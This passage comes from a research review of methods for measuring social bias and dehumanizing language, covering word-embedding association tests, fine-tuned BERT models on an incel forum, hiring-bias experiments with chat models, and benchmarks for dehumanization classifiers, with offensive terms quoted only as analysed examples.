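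The researchers tested it on GPT-2 and two versions of Mistral-7B, all small models by current standards. It reproduced the direction of all ten original WEAT associations in all three. Its correlations with human ratings of words ranged from 0.57 to 0.79. In the last experiment, they compared it with the models' own output:

| Task | RPAM and output | Human ratings and output |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct rates how pleasant 398 words are | Correlation 0.73 | Correlation 0.89 |
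| Mistral-7B classifies 804 phrases from film reviews | F1 0.74 | F1 0.93 |
| A GPT-2 trained on film reviews classifies 856 phrases | F1 0.92 | F1 0.92 |

These are strong relationships, since guessing would give an F1 of 0.5. But human ratings predicted the output at least as well as the measure did, so examining the model wasn't necessary to predict its answers. The experiment shows that RPAM can predict whether a model will call a word pleasant. Most of the test words are unrelated to social groups, so it doesn't show whether RPAM can predict unfair treatment of gay people or migrants. RPAM also needs next-word probabilities, which some companies don't release.

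Hiring is closer to the behaviour that people worry about. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small chat models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Half of the 40 job advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and the other half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

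| Candidate | Competitive wording | Collaborative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 |

The difference between the two wordings was significant for women but not for men. The researchers describe this as a penalty for women, but the gap between the sexes was larger in the collaborative advertisements, where women scored 0.42 higher than men, than in the competitive ones, where women scored 0.13 lower.

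The researchers then ran a WEAT on two embedding models, with the job titles or descriptions as targets and male and female words as attributes. The competitive advertisements were closer to the male words in all four tests, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. This is consistent with the ratings, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi call it indirect evidence because the ratings came from chat models, not these embedding models. A large effect is also unsurprising because they had chosen the advertisements' wording from published lists of masculine and feminine vocabulary.

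In the same study, the chat models' behaviour also depended on the task. When they played a job-seeker instead of a recruiter, the women's ratings were almost the same for both wordings (8.35 and 8.47). The advertisements had the same WEAT scores in both tasks, so the scores couldn't have predicted that the difference would disappear.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, directly tested the link between language models' associations and their decisions, using Chilean surnames that suggest high social status. Eight models were asked to divide 100 probability points between possible schools or universities for each surname. Seven gave significantly more points to high-status institutions for elite surnames than for common ones, with a gap of 62 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then scored profiles that were identical except for the surname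 for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid.

The surnames made little difference to the decisions. For five models, including Gemini, any effect was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was only 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The main profiles also came with explicit scoring weights, which left little room for a stereotype to affect the decisions. The study therefore shows most clearly that a model can have a strong association and not act on it, at least when it has better evidence. It used prompts rather than vectors to measure associations, so it isn't a direct test of WEAT.

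### Newspapers and software

A score can describe a newspaper's language accurately and still fail to predict what software does, because software also learns from its own training examples. A simple comment filter might average the vectors of a comment's n words and multiply the average by a vector u of learned weights. If someone changes the vector for "migrant" by Δ, the filter's score for a comment that contains the word changes by

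(u · Δ) / n

If u and Δ are at right angles, the result is zero, even if the change greatly lowers the label's cosine with disgust words. The filter may have learned to rely on threats and insults and to give no weight to the direction in which the vector moved. Modern chat models are even less closely tied to a newspaper's vectors, since they learn from many other sources and are then trained further on how to respond.

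A score can also misrepresent human attitudes but still give useful warning of how an AI system might behave. Suppose "gay" lies close to "filthy" only because a newspaper often condemns disgust at gay people. The score would misrepresent the journalists' attitudes, but a filter built on those vectors might learn to block comments that contain "filthy", and then also block harmless comments that contain "gay". An artefact of word frequency could cause similar errors, since the software uses the distorted vectors as they are.

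Software can also be unfair for reasons unrelated to the vectors. If the people who label its training examples mistake African American English for abuse, the software may learn to do the same. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore advise against using WEAT to measure bias in models, but still consider it a good way to describe human texts.

### Disgust and animal words

Mendelsohn and colleagues came closest to validating the disgust and vermin scores, by comparing them with human ratings of the most extreme paragraphs. Those ratings concern the views expressed in a paragraph, not public attitudes. None of the comparisons with surveys or reaction times measured whether people see a group as disgusting or less than human, and none of the tests on software used disgust or animal words as the attributes. Even the Spanish test for migrants used pleasant and unpleasant words.

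Researchers could fill both gaps fairly easily by asking people how disgusting they find each of 50 groups and where they would place each one on the drawing of human evolution. They could then check whether the groups' cosines with disgust and animal words predict the answers better than their cosines with unpleasant words do. If not, the scores probably measure only dislike.

To test whether the scores predict how software behaves, researchers could train comment filters on several sets of vectors in which "migrant" lies at different distances from disgust words, then count how often each filter blocks harmless comments about migrants. They should include both vectors trained on different newspapers and artificially adjusted ones, because a filter's response to an artificial change may not match its response to the differences between real newspapers.

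## Measuring dehumanizing language sentence by sentence

Unlike word2vec's vectors, the contextual embeddings produced by language models such as BERT can distinguish insults from rebuttals. BERT starts with a fixed vector for each word and updates it through a series of layers, using the other words in the sentence and their order. "Mice" therefore gets different vectors in a story about a laboratory and one about a restaurant kitchen. "Migrants" gets different vectors in "Migrants are vermin" and "Migrants are not vermin", and its vector can also reflect who is speaking if the text names the speaker.

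A score doesn't always reflect how a word is used in each sentence. Some researchers average a word's contextual vectors into one vector, and others judge each passage separately.

### The incel forum study

Baes and colleagues used 10.3 million posts from the forum Incels.is. For each year from 2018 to 2024, they fine-tuned a separate BERT model by continuing its training on that year's posts. As a check, they had the 2024 model fill in the missing last word of "Women deserve to be". It assigned "raped" a probability of 56%. Before fine-tuning, the probability was 1%, and the most likely word was "happy".

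They then measured disgust and association with animals as follows:

1. They ran every occurrence of a label through that year's model, with up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of surrounding text.
2. They averaged the vectors from the lower six layers, which hold most of the information about a word's general meaning.
3. They averaged the results over all occurrences in the year, so each label had one vector per year.
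4. They built vectors for the disgust and animal words in the same way and calculated the cosines.
5. They compared the scores of 60 labels for women with those of 39 labels for men.

They used the same procedure with 326 words about thoughts and feelings to measure whether forum users deny that a group has a mind. They measured agency with verbs, much as Mendelsohn and colleagues did. In the table, a higher score means more dehumanization.

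| Dimension | Women | Men | Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral disgust | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 (−0.14 to 0.62) |
| Association with animals | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.14 (−0.23 to 0.52) |
| Denial of mind | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.06 (−0.44 to 0.32) |
| Denial of agency | −0.61 | −0.62 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.27) |

None of the four differences was reliable, and none changed significantly over the years. With all four dimensions combined, women scored 0.10 standard deviations higher (95% interval −0.01 to 0.21). The p-value of 0.033 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only chance results in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, which is why the interval includes zero.

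Baes and colleagues also write that the forum evaluates women slightly more negatively than men, but the scores in their table are slightly more favourable to women. The words around women's labels had an average pleasantness of 0.57, compared with 0.56 for men's, and the measure based on verbs gave 0.24 for women and 0.23 for men.

### Does the forum dehumanize everyone?

Baes and colleagues conclude that dehumanization is a constant background on the forum and affects both women and men. They cite supporting evidence from Bogetić and colleagues, who found that 52% of the dehumanizing metaphors in posts from the same forum targeted women, 27% targeted incels themselves and 21% targeted other men. Many of the forum's labels for men are also insults, such as "cuck", "soyboy" and "manlet".

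The cosines alone can't show this, though, because women and men could also score equally on a forum where nobody was dehumanized. Baes and colleagues compare women's labels only with men's, not with "teacher" on the same forum or with "woman" in a model trained on ordinary text.

Another explanation is that the measure misses much of the hostility toward women. Researchers who read the posts have documented sexual insults, coded vocabulary and violent stories aimed mainly at women. Baes and colleagues acknowledge that their scores weren't designed to capture these and warn against concluding that the forum represents women and men equally. The sentence about what women "deserve" also suggests that the fine-tuned model had learned violent hostility that the cosines don't show, although Baes and colleagues report no matching test for men.

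The choice of labels may hide some of this hostility. Over the years, users moved from words like "girl" and "female" toward "foid" and "whore". If they wrote "foid" in the same kinds of sentence where they had once written "female", each word's typical contexts would stay the same, and the scores would hardly change even though the forum had become more insulting.

Both explanations could be partly true. But the second is a good reason not to read the small differences as evidence of equal treatment. The interval for disgust is also wide enough to include a moderate difference.

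Averaging also discards the distinction between attitudes a writer endorses and attitudes a writer only reports. Suppose each occurrence of a label has a vector of only two numbers. The first measures how much the sentence is about disgust. The second is positive if the writer endorses the disgust and negative if the writer rejects it. The vector for the disgust words is (1, 0), because a word list contains nothing about endorsement.

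| Forum | Average vector of the label | Cosine with disgust |
|---|---|---|
| Every post endorses the disgust | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| Every post rejects it | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 |
| Half endorse it and half reject it | (0.6, 0) | 1 |

The first two forums get the same score, and the forum where people argue about it gets the highest. Real vectors give less clear-cut results, but Baes and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their scores, which can't distinguish endorsement from quotation, sarcasm or irony. They did remove text automatically quoted in replies, which eliminates one common kind of reported speech.

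### Sexual prompts to ChatGPT

In *Dehumanization of LGBTQ+ Groups in Sexual Interactions with ChatGPT*, Leto, Vásquez and colleagues (2025) trained word2vec on about 38,000 messages from sexual conversations with ChatGPT. They removed ChatGPT's replies, so their results concern how users describe LGBTQ people, not how ChatGPT depicts them.

The researchers compared LGBTQ labels with the neutral terms "person", "people", "individual" and "individuals". Labels for all the LGBTQ groups were further than the neutral terms from vermin words and from words for objects, which the researchers added to measure mechanistic dehumanization. Labels for transgender people were the closest to moral disgust. Labels for lesbians were also closer to it than the neutral terms were, while labels for gay men and bisexual people were slightly further away. The outdated terms "homosexual" and "hermaphrodite" were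 closer to disgust, vermin and objects than other LGBTQ terms were.

The result for objects may have little to do with objectification, because the object list includes general words like "it", "this", "that" and "thing". These words probably share more contexts with "people" and "individual" than with the vocabulary of erotic stories.

Low disgust scores are also hard to interpret in this corpus. Among the LGBTQ terms, "twink" and a slur for gay men were the furthest from disgust. Leto and colleagues suggest that growing acceptance has led some users to see gay men as more desirable. But a writer who desires people can still treat them as objects. One prompt asks for a chapter about a lesbian couple who perform sexual acts for straight men. Leto and colleagues count it as dehumanizing, although it contains no disgust words.

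### Labelling passages one at a time

A more direct approach is to judge whether each passage dehumanizes anyone. People label a set of passages, and researchers train or prompt a language model to reproduce the labels. The labelling instructions can distinguish passages that endorse a dehumanizing view from those that only report one.

Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024), in *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, had two people label 918 passages from film subtitles and political forums. Passages that only recounted someone dehumanizing a person did not count as dehumanizing. The annotators' agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed that only 55 passages were dehumanizing. About 42% of these contained animal metaphors and only 9% contained moral disgust, so a disgust score alone would miss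 most of what these annotators considered dehumanizing.

With so few training examples, HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on abusive text, reached an F1 of only 0.59. A simple method based on the pleasantness of words scored 0.36.

Engelmann and colleagues also repeated the word2vec test on a larger collection of unlabelled passages and found that several ethnic labels were closer to animal words than "american" was. They give the example of a sentence saying that cruelty is cruelty whether the victim is a chicken or a malnourished member of an ethnic group. The sentence mentions a group near an animal word, but its point is that both can suffer.

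In *Beyond the Explicit*, Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues (2025) collected far more labels, for 16,000 English and German posts from Twitter and Reddit. They labelled animalistic and mechanistic dehumanization separately and divided each into explicit comparisons, such as calling people cockroaches, and implicit ones, such as describing them as childish or cold. For explicit comparisons, they told annotators to highlight only text that endorses the comparison, not text that argues against it.

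Annotators agreed fairly well on English animal comparisons (alpha of 0.58) but poorly on implicit animalistic dehumanization (0.29). The best model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached an average F1 of 0.77 in English. Most of the fine-tuned models correctly treated a post about earthworms as literal, so they could distinguish at least some literal uses of animal words from metaphors.

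In *Beyond Hate Speech*, Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models without further training. They used 906 dehumanizing posts in two tests. The first mixed them with 906 other posts, about half of them hateful, and the second with 906 posts that were all hateful but not dehumanizing. The table gives each method's best accuracy; guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Dehumanizing or other posts | Dehumanizing or otherwise hateful posts |
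|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7% | 68.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Cosine with disgust words | 53.4% | 54.8% |
| Cosine with vermin words | 53.5% | 55.1% |

The last two rows adapt measures that Mendelsohn and colleagues designed for large corpora, applying them to single posts by comparing each whole post with the word lists. These adaptations did barely better than guessing. The poor result for GPT-4.1 mini may be partly due to the prompts, since Assenmacher and colleagues got an average F1 of 0.73 from the full GPT-4.1 after giving it examples. All these models are well behind current ones, so the figures probably understate what a language model can do now.

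### Reported speech

A model can fail to recognize reported speech even when its instructions are good. Assenmacher and colleagues found that their models for implicit dehumanization had trouble with posts that reject a stereotype. One such post says that something would make a group "brainless sheep" but that the writer doesn't think they are. The models for explicit comparisons had less trouble, but the researchers found these patterns by reading examples and give no error rates.

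Saffari and colleagues didn't test reported speech separately, but the wording of their prompts affects how it should be labeled. In the prompt without examples, they asked whether each group is dehumanized "by the author". In the prompts with examples, which gave Claude its best results, they asked whether the group is "subjected to any form of dehumanization". If a journalist quotes a senator who calls migrants rats, the answer to the first question is no, but the answer to the second could well be yes. High accuracy on the second question therefore doesn't show that a model can identify who holds the dehumanizing attitude.

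Models can also react to a single word regardless of what the rest of the sentence means. Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences that use a slur to praise a group, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation service from Mistral still treated the slur as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Gligorić and colleagues reduced some errors of this kind by explaining the difference between use and mention in their prompts to GPT-4.

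### Errors that differ between groups

A classifier may make more mistakes about some groups than others. In the harder of their two tests, Saffari and colleagues found that Mistral was especially likely to mislabel other kinds of hate as dehumanization when the target was gay men, Chinese people or trans people. It more often missed real dehumanization of refugees and South Asians. Claude made fewer mistakes, but it missed relatively many cases of dehumanization of lesbians and immigrants.

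Claude's errors were mostly false alarms. Of the 906 posts that were hateful but not dehumanizing, it wrongly labelled 318 as dehumanizing, and it missed only about 73 of the dehumanizing posts. Most of the false alarms were posts that insulted a group without denying its humanity, so even the best of these models often mistook dislike for dehumanization.

Such errors can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose 1% of a newspaper's passages about each group are dehumanizing and a classifier detects 90% of them.

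| Group | Dehumanizing passages | Other passages wrongly flagged | All passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay men | 1% | 3% | 3.9% |
| Refugees | 1% | 1% | 1.9% |

The newspaper would seem to dehumanize gay men twice as often as refugees. Researchers can correct for this if they know the classifier's error rates for each group. If q is the share of passages it flags, r the share of dehumanizing passages it finds, and f the share of other passages it wrongly flags, the true share is

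p = (q − f) / (r − f)

For gay men, this gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.01, or 1%. To estimate r and f, people would have to label enough passages about each group from the newspaper, since error rates on social media may not apply to it.

False alarms are a bigger problem in newspapers than in these tests, where half the posts were dehumanizing. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the LGBTQ paragraphs from the *New York Times* would produce about 940 false alarms.

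### Metaphors for immigrants

In *When People are Floods* (2025), Julia Mendelsohn, who also led the *New York Times* study, and Ceren Budak replaced the yes-or-no label with a score for each text. They measured seven metaphors in 400,000 American tweets about immigration from 2018 and 2019. Three of the metaphors compare immigrants to creatures (animals, vermin and parasites), and the others compare them to water, war, a commodity or physical pressure.

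The score for a metaphor has two parts:

score = m / log(n + 1) + cos(t, c)

In the first part, m is the number of expressions in the tweet that a language model (GPT-4o in the main analysis) assigns to the metaphor, and n is the number of words in the tweet. In the second part, t is a vector for the whole tweet and c is the average vector of short sentences that use the metaphor, such as "they flood in" for water. Mendelsohn and Budak used sentences because the vector for the word "water" favoured literal uses, such as tweets about migrants crossing the sea. The second part can detect a metaphor even if no single expression clearly signals it.

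As a check on the scores, about eight people judged whether each of 1,600 tweets contained a metaphor. When a tweet counted as metaphorical if at least 30% of its judges saw a metaphor, a metaphorical tweet outscored a non-metaphorical one 73% of the time. Raising the threshold to 90% increased that figure to 87%, so the method works best on obvious metaphors.

Conservatives scored higher than liberals on all seven metaphors, with the largest gaps for war and water. But strongly liberal users scored higher than moderate liberals on the three creature metaphors. Mendelsohn and Budak read the 25 highest-scoring liberal tweets for each metaphor and found that some criticized conservatives for calling immigrants "rats" or an "infestation", quoting or paraphrasing their words. Other tweets protested that the authorities hunted and caged immigrants "like animals", and others applied the metaphor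 to political opponents.

Their score doesn't separate these uses from insults, so strongly liberal users may score higher partly because they object to the metaphors more often. Mendelsohn and Budak argue that even well-meant uses reinforce the metaphors. They cite an experiment by Utych in which animal metaphors increased support for restricting immigration, but also one by Hart in which animal and war metaphors reduced support for anti-immigration views. They write that it is an open question whether reporting a metaphor in order to reject it has similar effects.

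### One sentence under each method

The table shows how each method would treat this invented news sentence if it applied its own rules correctly: "The mayor condemned a senator who had called migrants rats."

| Method | Treatment of the sentence |
|---|---|
| word2vec | It pairs "migrants" with "rats" and gives both words much the same neighbours, which tends to bring their vectors together. |
| Yearly averages of BERT vectors | The vector for this occurrence of "migrants" can reflect the condemnation, but the average mixes it with every other occurrence. |
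| Metaphor score | One vermin metaphor in ten words adds 1 / log(11), or 0.42, to the vermin score, as it would in a ten-word insult. |
| Labels of Engelmann and colleagues | Not dehumanizing, because the writer only retells what the senator said. |
| Labels of Assenmacher and colleagues | Not dehumanizing, because the writer doesn't endorse the comparison. |
| Saffari and colleagues' prompt without examples | Not dehumanizing, because the author doesn't dehumanize migrants. |
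| Saffari and colleagues' prompts with examples | Possibly dehumanizing, because the senator does. |

For newspaper text, more than one label per passage would be better. A researcher could have a current model record whether a passage compares a group to animals, who makes the comparison, and whether the writer endorses it, rejects it or reports it without comment. The researcher could then count reported comparisons separately from endorsed ones.

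However, labels for single passages can't fully replace the embedding scores. If the vermin result for the *New York Times* comes from small habits of wording across thousands of articles, those habits may not be detectable in any single article.
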